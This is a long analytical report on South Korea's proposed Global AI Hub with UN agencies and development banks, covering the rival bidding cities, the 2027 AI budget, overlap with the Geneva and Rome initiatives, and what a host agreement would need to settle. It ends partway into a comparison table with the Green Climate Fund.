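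The officials did not describe the platform in detail. It would presumably include computing power, secure storage, a collection of models, and engineers to help the agencies' own staff. It would be built first to cut costs, since the nine organisations now largely buy or rent these resources separately.

However, a platform that engineers design before they know the projects may suit none of them. A refugee agency needs strict control over who can see identities, while a food agency may mostly need to process satellite images quickly. Software developers often avoid this problem by building for one or two real users and generalising later. The hub could start with the WFP's hunger map and the WHO's outbreak monitoring, which are already in daily use and whose teams know what they lack.

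The platform also needs more agreement than individual projects, which need only one agency and one willing country. The agencies would have to settle common rules on data, security and who pays, and most of the early money would go on equipment and staff before anyone outside the hub benefited. A government that wanted quick results might start with a few showcase projects and leave the platform for later, but it would then be funding more of the separate projects that the plan was meant to replace.

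### An illustration: food deliveries before a flood

The following example and its figures are invented. Suppose that floods often cut off a remote district where the WFP delivers food. The WFP can send trucks early and pay an extra $40,000 for storage and spoilage, or wait and pay an extra $400,000 for aircraft if the road closes.

Sending the trucks early is cheaper on average when the chance of closure is above $40,000 ÷ $400,000, or 10 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance, waiting costs $100,000 on average, so the trucks should go, while at 5 per cent it costs $20,000. The WFP would therefore benefit from a tool that estimates the chance of closure for each road a week or two ahead. Google and the European Union's Copernicus programme already publish river flood forecasts. The new part would be a model that uses these forecasts to predict which roads trucks will be unable to use.

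| What the project needs | Who might supply it |
|---|---|
| Data | The WFP (truck and warehouse records), the country's road authority (past closures), public satellite services (rainfall) |
| Computing power | The Korean government or a Korean company, through the hub |
| Model | Engineers at the hub, working with WFP logistics staff |
| Field test | The WFP's country office and the national government |
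| Money for a national system | A development bank |

The engineers would train the model on past closures but hold back the records of one or two rainy seasons to test it. About a quarter of the roads given a 25 per cent chance of closing should have closed in those seasons. If the model gave a 5 per cent chance to roads whose true chance was 20 per cent, the WFP would wait, at an average cost of $80,000, when sending trucks early would have cost $40,000.

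Next, the country office could run the model for a season without acting on it, to see whether it still worked on new weather. It could then use the model in some districts and compare the costs with those in similar districts that planned deliveries the old way.

In the second stage of the Korean plan, the WFP would connect the model to its normal delivery planning. UNICEF could use the same forecasts for vaccines and UNHCR for camp supplies, at little extra cost, because the road data and the model would already exist. This reuse is the best argument for a shared platform. The hub's policy staff could also publish a standard way for governments to record road closures, which would make the model easier to use in the next country.

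Food deliveries are an easy case because the data contains nothing about individuals and the WFP can see within days whether a forecast was right. Disease surveillance would be much harder, so success with deliveries would not prove that the hub could manage it. A model that looks for outbreaks works better with health records, which hospitals have good reasons not to release. Governments may also hesitate to report early signs of an outbreak, because other countries can respond by restricting travel and trade.

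### The development banks' part

At the ceremony, Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol proposed linking the hub with a separate AI hub for the development banks. According to Digital Today, he expected benefits ranging from "identifying demand, developing models and conducting demonstrations" to larger AI projects in developing countries. The UN agencies would find a need and test a solution, and the banks would help pay to expand it.

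UN agencies can often pay for a trial in a few districts but seldom for a national system. When the World Bank launched its Korean centre, it noted that nearly a third of the world was still offline and that fewer than 1 per cent of people in low-income countries used generative AI. Tools for clinics or farmers cannot spread far in such places without networks, electricity and training, all of which development banks lend for. But a successful trial does not guarantee a loan. The country's government has to want the loan, and could choose to borrow for a road or a power station instead. The bank's board also has to approve it, and suppliers normally have to compete for the contracts.

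The World Bank's centre is the only part of the bank hub already operating. The bank launched it at a ceremony in Seoul on 1 December 2025 as the Korea-World Bank Group Global Digital Knowledge Center. A World Bank brochure gives its address as an office tower in Songdo. The centre works on digital infrastructure, public services and the digital economy, and uses AI in all three.

By May 2026 the bank was calling it the Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center. *Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center* (Choi, 2026) describes a centre that carries out research and gives technical help within the bank's country programmes. It also awards grants for new ideas and for putting them into practice, and ties these grants to loans the bank is making or preparing. The grants are the closest existing equivalent to the link Koo described, because they connect a small experiment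 to a large source of money. Korean ministries and digital agencies supply experts, and the centre plans a collection of AI products from private companies.

The centre is small, with a target of eight staff, according to Choi. In May the bank was still recruiting them and inviting proposals for the first grants. A Korean press release on the opening called the centre the World Bank's only digital think tank and an incubator for all the bank's digital and AI projects. Eight people could hardly incubate all those projects for a bank that works in more than 100 countries, although they can call on colleagues elsewhere. The centre mostly planned events for its first year: a cybersecurity academy in July, and an AI academy and a global digital summit in October. The summit was apparently the one in Seoul where Bae promised that the hub would launch soon.

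The ADB also plans an AI centre in South Korea. On 3 May 2026, during the bank's annual meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, Koo signed a memorandum of understanding for the Center for AI Innovation and Development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). The centre would build AI into aid projects and help developing countries improve their AI skills. Koo also asked the ADB to join the Global AI Hub, and its president expressed support. The Asia Business Daily names the president as Masatsugu Asakawa, but he had left the post by then. A notice from the President of Uzbekistan (2026), who received the bank's delegation the same day, names Masato Kanda.

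Koo seems to have recruited widely in Samarkand, since he also asked Singapore's second finance minister, Indranee Rajah, to cooperate on the hub. The five banks were probably easier to persuade than the UN agencies, because South Korea is a shareholder in all five and its finance ministry deals with them routinely.

The IDB, the EBRD and CABEI do not appear to have announced AI centres in South Korea, and Digital Today does not report separate tasks for them. They would extend the hub's reach to Latin America, eastern Europe and Central Asia. The Korea-Africa AI hub planned with the African Development Bank is another separate project. Koo's "MDB AI Hub" may therefore become several small centres with different owners, and someone will have to coordinate them with one another and with the UN agencies.

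### Would the hub repeat work done in Geneva and Rome?

South Korea's proposed centre would join several other AI initiatives, including AI for Good and the UN computing centre's planned test environment in Geneva, and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome. Donors or member states could reasonably ask why nine organisations with shrinking budgets need another one.

The Rome hub is the closest comparison. UNDP leads it with Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy, and the G7 has endorsed it. It brings African start-ups together with companies from G7 countries and has its own money to invest alongside partners in Africa. Its staff then try to record how a successful product spread, so that the next user does not have to start from nothing. UNDP calls these records "diffusion pathways".

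The main example is DeepLeaf, the Moroccan start-up that opened its crop-diagnosis model to other African developers. UNDP reports that DeepLeaf's advice now reaches millions of farmers. Cyber 4.0, an Italian cybersecurity centre, teaches African start-ups to protect their systems. Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid, is testing whether satellite images sharpened by the Tunisian company NextAV can help it design and monitor infrastructure.

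These are useful results for a hub that opened in June 2025, but they come from UNDP's own description, which gives no total for the money invested or the number of products in use. It is also unclear how many of its farmers DeepLeaf would have reached without the hub. The Terna project is still a trial, and it serves an Italian company's needs. Italy has tied the hub to its foreign and industrial policy, including the Mattei Plan, its programme for closer relations with Africa. Kim Dong-hwan's wish to involve Korean companies therefore has a precedent at a UN-backed centre, but that precedent does not show whether such a link is good for the countries the hub is meant to help.

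South Korean officials do not seem to have answered the charge of duplication directly. Their descriptions of the hub suggest the reply that the UN's work on AI in Geneva is discussion, while South Korea would build and test it. This distinction holds fairly well for AI for Good, which mainly produces meetings, competitions and training. It is weaker for the computing centre's test environment and hardly applies to the work in Rome, which is already practical.

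Officials have also described a role for the hub that is not strictly practical. In June, labour minister Kim Young-hoon told the ILO's annual conference that the government would set up the hub "to lead discussions on international labor agendas and cooperation", according to SBS Star's *Labor Minister Kim Younghoon at ILO Conference*. The ILO already holds such discussions in Geneva.

There are better arguments for the hub. The Rome hub involves one UN agency and concentrates on Africa, while the Korean plan has nine organisations, five banks and no regional limit. Agency staff would work in the same place every day, which neither an annual summit nor an online portal allows. South Korea can also offer its hospitals, water systems and public offices for trials. But a tool that works in a well-equipped Korean hospital may fail in a clinic with unreliable electricity and paper records, so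 the hub would still need partners in poorer countries for the most important trials.

Existing centres could be those partners. In July 2026 the head of South Korea's National Information Society Agency promoted the hub at a meeting in Kazakhstan with UNDP and the Astana Civil Service Hub, a body that helps governments improve their administration. The Astana hub's chairman, Alikhan Baimenov, said his organisation could complement the Korean project by testing new AI methods, according to UNDP (2026). The three organisations and South Korea's interior ministry already run a joint programme on digital government, which has grown from seven to twelve countries. The Korean hub would duplicate less work if it used this network instead of building its own.

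Something similar could happen with Rome, since UNDP belongs to both projects. In June, South Korea and Italy put AI at the centre of a five-year cooperation plan. In August, Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Chungcheong Province, visited the Rome hub and said he hoped for a formal partnership, possibly through a memorandum of understanding. But his visit concerned his province's ties with Rome, and UNDP's account of it does not mention the Global AI Hub. UNDP has not publicly explained how it would divide its work between the two projects.

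### The working groups since May

In May, the government, the UN agencies and the banks planned to keep permanent channels open between meetings and to set up working groups that would write an implementation plan in phases. As of early December, they do not appear to have published the plan, the groups' membership or any results. The groups may have met in private. In late May, officials said they were negotiating with the UN over staff.

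Public activity since then has mostly been promotion, such as the July briefing for diplomats and Bae's October speech. 박 reported that Bae again listed climate, health and food as the problems the hub would address.

The descriptions have become hardly more precise in six months. In late November, 김 gave much the same list of activities as the May statement. No agency has publicly named a first project, a country for a trial or a dataset it would share. The lack of a plan matters now because the government is about to ask cities to propose sites. Without knowing what the hub will do, a city can offer land and an office tower, but it cannot sensibly decide how much computing power to provide or which hospitals, farms or ports to make available for tests.

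## The contest among Korean cities and the budget, June to December 2026

The Ministry of Science and ICT will choose the hub's site through a competition among local governments. In June, 박 reported that the government had secured 500 million won (about 330,000 dollars) for the selection work, which the ministry leads with the National Information Society Agency. The money came from the year's first supplementary budget, which the National Assembly passed in April, weeks after the signing in Geneva.

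That sum could pay for a study of what the hub needs, a panel of judges and some site visits. It shows that the government was serious about choosing a place, but it would not pay for a campus, so it does not show how much the government would spend there.

### A call that has not opened

As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have invited proposals. On 30 November, *인천, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치전 본격화* (이홍석, 2026) still described Incheon as preparing for the call. In August, The Asia Business Daily had reported that the government would invite bids in the second half of the year and name the site between late 2026 and early 2027.

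Incheon now expects a call for proposals in December, submissions in January and a decision around February. The ministry does not seem to have confirmed these dates. If they are right, cities will have only a few weeks over the new year to write their proposals. That would favour cities that started early and make it hard for others to join.

The ministry has apparently not published its selection criteria either. How it weights them could decide the contest, because the bidders have different strengths. Extra points for existing international organisations would help Incheon, and points for research would help Daejeon. Busan and Goyang would gain if the ministry wanted offices quickly. It is also unclear whether the UN agencies and banks, whose staff will have to live in the chosen city, will have a say.

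### The bidders

Four cities have publicly declared bids. None has published a sum of money that it would contribute.

| City | Site | Transport | International bodies | AI and test facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon | Songdo is the main attraction; no building named | Incheon airport and port | 15 in Songdo, including the Green Climate Fund | Airport, port and smart-city systems; biotechnology cluster |
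| Goyang | KINTEX, the country's largest convention centre | About 40 minutes to Incheon airport and 18 to Seoul Station | None cited | Ilsan Technovalley and media districts, due by 2027 |
| Busan | Offices in Centum City in 2027; a dedicated base there by 2030 | Major port; about two and a half hours from Seoul by fast train | The UN Memorial Cemetery | Data centres, port, finance and smart-city districts |
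| Daejeon | Daedeok research district; no building named | About an hour from Seoul by fast train | None cited | KAIST and state research institutes |

Incheon has the most obvious case. Its mayor, Park Chan-dae, made the hub a central task after taking office in July and put a vice mayor in charge of a dedicated team. On 30 November about 100 people, including local members of parliament and staff of international organisations, attended a ceremony to adopt a joint declaration supporting the bid. At the ceremony, Park argued that the city had long worked with international organisations on climate and health, which the hub is also meant to address. The city's Songdo district also has the World Bank's digital centre.

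To add a technical side to its bid, Incheon plans to launch a council of companies, universities and public bodies on 16 December. The council's four working groups already met in November. 김 reports that one group will arrange trials with the companies that run the airport and the port. Another will help successful products reach local companies and foreign markets. It includes the Telecommunications Technology Association, which draws up Korean technical standards. Trials in a port would suit the WFP, which moves food around the world, better than they would suit the WHO or the ILO. The council's emphasis on local business suggests that Incheon would want the council even without the hub.

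Goyang, just north-west of Seoul, offers the hub immediate use of KINTEX's offices and meeting rooms. It also wants to teach international AI law with the Judicial Research and Training Institute, which would fit the hub's policy work, and to promote an "AI for Peace" theme based on its position near the North Korean border. That location may appeal less to foreign staff with families. The mayor hopes that one international organisation would attract others and help turn a commuter town into a city with its own economy, but this gives the agencies no reason to choose Goyang.

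Busan has made the most specific offer of premises. 권 (2026) reported on 28 October, in *'글로벌 AI 허브 유치하겠다' 부산시 AI 대전환 전략 발표*, that the city would provide ready-to-use offices in its Centum City business district in 2027 and prepare a permanent base in the district's Unicorn Tower by 2030. This two-stage plan suits the project because nobody yet knows how large it will be.

The city signed a cooperation agreement the same day with partners that cover most of what a foreign organisation would need. They include Intel Korea and the Korean cloud company Megazone Cloud for computing, Pusan National University for research, and Royal Russell, a British school, for employees' children. The body that manages the UN Memorial Cemetery, where soldiers from the Korean War are buried, also signed. The cemetery gives Busan a historical link with the UN, though hardly any experience of hosting UN development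 work. Busan counts more than 7,600 digital companies with about 41,000 workers, so the hub could probably find local engineers.

Daejeon presents itself as the place to check whether AI solutions work. It signed an agreement with 36 institutions on 16 November, according to *허태정시장,‘글로벌 AI 허브’유치 본격 행보* (이권형, 2026). The institutions include KAIST, where the project's co-designer Kim Woo-chang was a professor, and state institutes for electronics, energy, biotechnology and measurement. Under the city's plan, the institutes would help with AI policy and standards and provide test facilities, while the universities would run training.

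Daejeon's offer matches the hub's stated functions better than any other city's, because testing a medical or energy system takes specialists and equipment as well as an office. But the agencies may not need to be near the laboratories to use them, which would weaken the city's case. Its rivals could also cite the September 2025 fire at the state data centre in Daejeon, although the city's research institutes were not responsible for it.

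Osan, Cha Ji-ho's constituency, also wants the hub, as 박 reported in July. The ministry chooses the city, but if Osan submits a proposal, the other cities will want to be sure that Cha has no part in judging it.

South Chungcheong Province, which borders Daejeon, has shown interest in this kind of institution but apparently has not declared a bid. According to UNDP, its governor, Park Soo-hyun, said during his August visit to the AI hub in Rome that most other Korean local governments had concentrated on AI for industry, while his own policy gave equal weight to AI's effects on people. That approach is close to the aims of the Global AI Hub.

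The mayors of Incheon, Busan and Daejeon all belong to the president's Democratic Party, so the government cannot reward one ally without disappointing at least two others. This gives it a strong reason to publish clear criteria and follow them.

### The capital region or the rest of the country

Just over half of South Korea's people live in the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and the surrounding Gyeonggi Province), which covers about an eighth of the country's land. For decades, governments have tried to spread jobs and public institutions more evenly, for example by moving most ministries to the new city of Sejong. Incheon, Goyang and Osan are in the capital region, while Busan and Daejeon are outside it. In their published bids, the cities mostly avoid attacking one another over location, but the ministry can hardly ignore it when comparing them.

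The argument for the capital region is mainly about foreign staff, who would have better flights, more international schools, more jobs for their partners, and embassies and ministries close by. When the government moved public companies to provincial cities in the 2010s, many employees left their families in or near Seoul. Those companies had to move, but a UN agency can send fewer people. The agencies have also been cutting staff, so they may not want to add a long domestic journey to every visit.

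Busan and Daejeon could reply that UN bodies do not need to be in a capital city. Geneva is not the capital of Switzerland, and the UN's climate secretariat is in Bonn, which has not been Germany's seat of government since 1999. Offices and housing are also cheaper outside the Seoul area, which should matter to organisations short of money. Busan has a large port for trials and Daejeon has laboratories, so neither city would have to start from nothing. South Korea would also look inconsistent if it promised to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries but ignored its own poorer regions.

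The last point is politically useful but probably the weakest reason to choose a site, because the hub would employ far too few people to change the balance between regions. Geneva and Bonn are better evidence, although both had decades to build their international communities, while Songdo has had more than ten years. If the ministry's main worry is that the agencies will not send enough staff, Incheon is the safest choice.

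The government could also put the offices near Seoul and run trials in other cities. This would please more mayors, and most of the trials will have to happen elsewhere anyway. The plan would work badly if the ministry also split the offices, because one of the best arguments for the hub is that staff from different agencies could work together every day.

The ministry already spends a good deal on AI outside the capital. Its draft budget for 2027 raised research funding for regional AI projects from 177 billion won to 334.5 billion, according to *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026). The money goes to four regions in the south, one of which includes Busan. A minister who chose Incheon or Goyang could cite this programme as evidence that the government had not neglected the provinces. That argument would not reassure people in Daejeon, which lies outside all four regions.

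### Seven AI zones and a university hub

Busan is also one of the seven places in the government's plan for Asia-Pacific AI zones, a programme that grew out of the 2025 APEC summit. The others are the merged city of Jeonnam-Gwangju, Daegu, and the provinces of North Jeolla, South Gyeongsang, North Chungcheong and Gangwon. All seven are outside the capital region and already had AI and digital innovation centres. *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry and its IT industry agency took applications from organisations in these places between 7 and 23 September.

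The zones are for companies, and the programme gives priority to groups that include a foreign AI company and are led by a Korean one. In the first year, the groups test a product on a local problem. Examples include on-demand self-driving buses and software that connects a factory's production data with that of its suppliers. In the second year, they get help finding customers abroad, attracting investment and meeting foreign rules, including the European Union's AI Act.

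The seven zones receive an average of 2.3 billion won each over two years, or about 16 billion won (some 11 million dollars) in total. They do not need approval from any UN agency, which may explain why the ministry could start them while the hub still had no host city. Some of the zones' experience could be useful to the hub, because they are to offer foreign workers help with visas, housing, tax, schools, hospitals and jobs for family members, and the hub's staff would need most of the same help.

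Another project, the "UNU Hub", is further along than the Global AI Hub. Kookmin University in Seoul set it up in November as South Korea's first official research base with the United Nations University, the UN's Tokyo-based research and teaching institution. According to 서울신문's *국민대, 국내 최초 유엔대 협력 연구거점 ‘UNU 허브’ 설립* (2026), the hub will do joint research on governing AI and digital technology, and help developing countries adopt digital systems. It also plans joint master's and doctoral programmes and short courses.

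The UNU Hub overlaps with the policy and training work that Korean officials want for the Global AI Hub, but the United Nations University is not among the nine organisations in the May declaration. A partnership between two universities is much easier to arrange than a campus for nine organisations. Kookmin already had a campus, teachers and students, so it did not need a national contest for a site.

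### The hub in the 2027 budget

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It kept the science ministry's AI spending at the 9.4 trillion won the government proposed in September, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. The government has not published a figure for the hub.

The nearest thing to one is in the September draft. The ministry divided its AI money into four blocks and put the hub under "AI inclusive society", according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The figures below come from that article and from 장's breakdown of the same draft.

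| Block of the science ministry's AI budget | 2026 (billion won) | 2027 draft (billion won) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level AI models and technology | 2,614.6 | 5,593.7 | 114% |
| AI services and use | 1,206.7 | 1,861.1 | 54% |
| AI inclusive society, including the hub | 974.4 | 1,170.7 | 20% |
| Three megaprojects | 298.1 | 795.6 | 167% |
| Total | 5,093.8 | 9,421.1 | 85% |

The block that contains the hub grew much more slowly than the other three. Education makes up most of what the ministry has described in it. Universities that specialise in AI get 185 billion won, and their number rises from 18 to 67. Other items include training for researchers, digital services for villages and a national AI competition. The programmes with published amounts total about 473 billion won, leaving roughly 700 billion for the rest of the block. The hub's share must be smaller than that, probably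 far smaller, because the remainder must also cover new graduate schools and other international work.

Even a published line in this budget would not show the hub's full cost, because the foreign ministry could pay contributions to the agencies and the finance ministry could put money into funds at the development banks. The chosen city may provide the building. The science ministry's 9.4 trillion won was 57 per cent of the government's planned AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won.

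The missing figure matters most to the cities, which must soon decide what to offer. A mayor who expects the state to pay the rent would write a different proposal from one who expects the city to pay it for ten years. The cities could also bid against one another with local taxpayers' money before they know how many people the agencies will send.

Computing power is a related uncertainty. The largest item in the ministry's AI budget is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, which the government wants for a Korean model that can compete with the world's best. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, has asked the government to publish its allocation rules early and to reserve some processors for small companies and university laboratories, 김 reported. If the agencies use the same machines, they will join a long queue. The National AI Computing Centre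 might ease the shortage, but the government does not expect to complete it until 2028.

The hub also has to compete for attention with projects that offer more to Korean business. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru said the government should judge its AI budget by how many companies grow and the economic value they create. A centre that helps a health ministry in another country would do badly by that measure unless Korean companies supplied the tools. Businesspeople and academics commenting on the new budget mostly wanted the government to buy more Korean AI and spread its support more widely.

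### What officials meant by "soon"

In October three senior officials described the hub, or something close to it, to foreign audiences. The first was Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who had signed the letter of intent. On 7 October he told 24 ambassadors at a lunch in Seoul that South Korea would establish a Global AI Hub to bring together international organisations, development banks, industry and universities. His guests came from 22 countries, including China, India, Sweden and the Netherlands.

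Ryu gave no date. 홍 (2026), reporting on the lunch in *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 ‘글로벌 AI 허브’ 구축"*, added that the government was working to set up an office in South Korea. An office is much smaller than a campus, and the ministry could open one before choosing a city.

On 19 October Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said at a meeting of ministers during the World Bank's summit in Seoul that the hub would launch "soon", 박 reported. He described it as a joint platform of the Korean government and international organisations. Six weeks later, the ministry still did not appear to have asked the cities for proposals.

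"Soon" cannot have meant a working campus within weeks. On Incheon's timetable, the government would choose a site about four months after Bae spoke, and the winning city would then have to prepare the building. Busan could offer temporary offices in 2027, but its permanent base would not be ready until 2030. Goyang could probably be quicker because KINTEX already exists.

Bae may have meant the office that Hong mentioned, with a small staff to prepare the rest. This is the most plausible reading, and it would let the government announce a launch without waiting for the site. He may also have expected the contest to move faster, since in August a decision by year-end still seemed possible. Or he may just have wanted to encourage the ministers he was addressing, whose countries the hub might one day serve. The ITU had already called the May ceremony a launch, so another launch would not necessarily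 mean the hub had started work.

The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, spoke at the same summit on 20 October. The Korea Herald reports that South Korea was working with six development banks on an AI hub that would bring together their AI cooperation centres in the country. His stated goal of including every country apparently referred to this hub, which his predecessor, Koo Yun-cheol, had proposed in May. The same goal could also describe the separate Global AI Hub.

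The May declaration on the Global AI Hub included only five banks. The sixth may be the African Development Bank, which is planning its own AI hub with South Korea. Lee gave no date or amount, so his pledge does not fill the gap in the budget.

But it could affect the choice of city. The World Bank's centre is already in Songdo, and the finance ministry will presumably want the other banks' centres near it. If the science ministry also wants the banks and the UN agencies to work side by side, Incheon has an advantage that the other bidders cannot easily match.

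## What a host agreement must settle before the hub can open

The letter of intent and the May declaration left nearly every practical term for later. South Korea has concluded several host agreements, so the likely subjects of this one are fairly easy to predict. Its agreement with the Green Climate Fund has 20 articles, which cover matters including the fund's legal status, its flag and its staff's pensions.

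South Korea's agreement for a much smaller body also has 20 articles. In January 2012 the government and the UN agreed to set up a regional centre in Incheon for UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission. The centre helps governments in Asia and the Pacific adopt and apply the commission's legal texts. It has a handful of staff, some of them lawyers on loan, and the city of Incheon has provided most of its funding, at first about $500,000 a year. The agreement, published in the UN's treaty series (United Nations, 2012), is a good guide to what the UN normally asks of South Korea.

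### Legal status and immunities

A body with legal personality can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The UNCITRAL centre does not need its own legal personality, because the UN acts through it. The hub has no single parent organisation, so unless an agreement gave it legal personality, another body would have to sign its leases and hire its engineers. One of the nine organisations could do this for the rest. The UN's shared computing centre in Geneva already uses the WHO's legal personality this way.

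Existing treaties provide many of the immunities. In 1992 South Korea joined the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, which covers UNDP, UNICEF, UNEP, UNHCR and the WFP. A 1947 convention covers specialised agencies such as the ILO, the ITU and the WHO, but each state accepts it separately for each agency. The IOM relies largely on agreements with individual countries, and the development banks have their own charters. Staff in the hub from different organisations could therefore have different legal protection, and a new agreement could give them the same protection.

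The agencies are unlikely to move in before a host agreement is settled. The Green Climate Fund, which has been planning regional offices, requires a host country to recognise its immunities before it sets up there, and has written a model host country agreement. If the nine organisations each bring a standard text, Korean officials will have to reconcile the texts or sign several agreements.

Immunity can stop people harmed by a UN agency from suing it, and AI makes this old problem more serious. If an agency's diagnostic tool missed a tumour during a trial at a Korean hospital, the patient could not sue the agency in a Korean court unless the agency waived its immunity. The UNCITRAL agreement provides for three arbitrators to settle disputes between the UN and the government, but a patient could not use that procedure. The 1946 convention does oblige the UN to provide some way of settling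 private claims. The hub's agreement could require insurance, or make the hospital or a Korean operator liable during trials.

### Premises and staff

The UN controls the UNCITRAL centre's premises. Korean officials need the director's consent to enter, but in a fire they can presume consent if they cannot reach the director in time. Korean law still applies inside, except where the agreement or the 1946 convention provides otherwise. The centre can use its rooms only for its own functions.

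Those rules suit an office better than a building where Korean companies and UN staff test products together. A company would struggle to run its own business from rooms reserved for the UN's official work, and the police would need to know which rooms they could enter with an ordinary warrant. The simplest solution is probably to separate the agencies' offices from the shared laboratories and give only the offices full protection.

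Host agreements often leave staff numbers out of the main text. In the UNCITRAL case, the two sides agreed to settle the number and grade of UN officials separately, according to the centre's needs and the money available. The UN recruits the officials under its own rules, and they count as UN officials whatever their nationality.

The reported talks about the share of Koreans at the hub are awkward because a fixed quota for UN posts would conflict with the principle that the UN hires mainly on merit, with attention to a wide geographical spread. South Korea could more easily lend civil servants and engineers, pay for junior posts reserved for Koreans, or employ Koreans in a technical centre of its own. It is also unclear what each side wants. The government may be seeking a minimum share of Koreans, while the agencies may want a maximum so that the hub does not look like a Korean ministry.

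Joining the UN staff would not exempt Korean men from military service, because South Korea made a reservation on this point when it joined the 1946 convention.

### Who pays, and who decides

The UNCITRAL agreement commits the government to a substantial contribution, subject to Korean law and each year's budget, but leaves the amount to a separate arrangement. Even a binding host agreement may therefore guarantee very little money. In March, Breeze in Busan asked whether the hub would be a permanent national commitment or a project that politicians could reopen every year. It also argued that office space would cost little compared with staff, information security, legal and language services, and programmes.

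Computing power would add a recurring expense. A promise to buy processors for the opening would be worth much less to the agencies than a promise to replace outdated ones. The host agreement, or a separate funding agreement, would have to divide these costs among the central government, the host city, the banks and the agencies, and state what happens when the first period of Korean funding ends.

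Whoever pays for the hub will want a say in its work. Giving each of the nine organisations one vote on a governing board would let them outvote the government on how to spend its money, but a government veto would make the hub look much less independent. A workable compromise would be a joint committee that controls the shared budget and platform, while each agency keeps control of its own staff, projects and data. The committee would still need a rule for deciding which agency's project gets to use the processors first.

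### Data and models

The UNCITRAL agreement protects the centre's archives from search and forbids censorship of its official communications. It also requires the centre to respect Korean intellectual property law. These terms are enough for an office that collects court judgments, but the hub would need much more detailed ones if it held refugees' identities or patients' records.

If UNHCR kept refugee records on its own servers and premises, its immunity would shield them from Korean courts and police. UNHCR's internal policy would decide who could see them, and Korea's privacy regulator could not enforce the Personal Information Protection Act against it. If UNHCR instead put the records on computers run by a Korean company or ministry, the act would bind the operator, and a prosecutor could ask a court to make it hand over the files. The 1946 convention protects UN property whoever holds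 it, so UNHCR would have a strong legal objection, but the operator might comply before UNHCR could object. The risk is plausible in South Korea because its intelligence service has an obvious interest in people who have fled North Korea.

An explicit clause extending the agency's immunity to outside servers would reduce this risk. Luxembourg set a precedent in 2017, when it agreed to give Estonian government servers in a local data centre protection similar to an embassy's. The agreement could also require the operator to tell the agency about any demand for its data, and let the agency hold the encryption keys. The country that health records come from may still restrict their export, whatever South Korea promises.

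The agreement must also settle who owns the models built at the hub. Korean engineers using state-owned processors might build a model that predicts road closures from a foreign government's records and the WFP's knowledge of logistics. The hub could publish such models for anyone to use, or let each contributor use them freely while selling licences to others. In 전자신문, Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru wants Korean companies and research institutes to do joint research at the hub. They will need to know in advance whether they can sell the results, and the country that supplied the data will want to know whether it must pay for them.

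### Four possible legal forms

How much of this needs a new treaty depends on the hub's legal status. South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties that concern important international organisations, involve matters that need legislation, or impose a heavy financial burden.

| Form | What the UN side would have to do | What the National Assembly would have to do | Closest example |
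|---|---|---|---|
| New organisation by treaty | Agencies support or join it; enough governments ratify the treaty | Consent to the founding treaty and the headquarters agreement | Global Green Growth Institute |
| Joint UN programme | Governing bodies approve it; one organisation usually administers it | Probably consent to the host agreement; approve funds | UNAIDS |
| Separate agency offices in one building | Each organisation approves its own office and terms | Approve funds; consent to any agreement with major new immunities or costs | UN offices in Songdo's G-Tower |
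| Korean-run centre with UN partners | Each organisation signs a partnership agreement | Approve funds, and a law if the centre needs one | The Green Growth Institute in its first two years |

The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), which promotes low-carbon development, shows how long the treaty route can take. South Korea founded it in 2010 as a non-profit under domestic law, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*. Governments signed a treaty in Rio de Janeiro on 20 June 2012 to make it an international organisation, and the treaty took effect on 18 October, according to GGGI's (2017) template for agreements with its members. South Korea and the institute signed the headquarters agreement in January 2013. The National Assembly ratified it on 25 June, with 199 of the 215 lawmakers present in favour, GGGI (2013) reported.

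The process took a year from the signing in Rio, and South Korea already had a working institute and other governments willing to join. For the hub, it has mainly courted the heads of organisations. A treaty would normally need governments to join, although organisations sometimes can too. The WHO is a member of the International Vaccine Institute in Seoul, which has its own *Headquarters Agreement* with South Korea.

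A joint programme would be closest to the UN-wide platform that the prime minister's office described on 10 March. UNAIDS, the best-known example, brings together several UN bodies, and the WHO handles its administration. But Guterres proposed in his 2025 reform plan to close UNAIDS as a separate body by the end of 2026, so it would be a difficult time to ask the same governing bodies to create another joint programme.

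The known facts best fit a hub made up of separate agency offices in one building, next to a technical centre that South Korea runs and largely pays for. Each organisation signed the letter in its own name, and UNICEF wants a formal staff presence inside the hub under a host country agreement. Nobody has published a draft treaty or a resolution to create a joint programme. The talks about a Korean share of the staff also make more sense if some of them would work for a Korean centre. This arrangement would let the first few agencies start without waiting for the rest, but the shared platform would depend heavily on the Korean government.

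### How long the Green Climate Fund took

The Green Climate Fund is the most useful precedent because it went through every stage, from a contest between countries to a working headquarters. Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland, South Korea and Switzerland presented offers to the fund's board in August 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Informe del Fondo Verde para el Clima* (2012). A committee of board members assessed the offers against criteria the board had adopted. On 20 October, the board chose Songdo by consensus (Green Climate Fund, *Selection of the host country of the Fund*, 2012).

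The board reviewed a draft headquarters agreement five months later and authorised its co-chairs to sign, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Headquarters Agreement* (2013). One co-chair signed in Songdo with the Korean foreign minister on 10 June 2013, eight days after a first signing in Bonn. The agreement took effect on 27 August, according to UNFCCC's *Informe del Fondo Verde para el Clima* (2013). IISD (2013) reported that the headquarters opened on 4 December.

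| Step | Green Climate Fund | Months after selection | Global AI Hub in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
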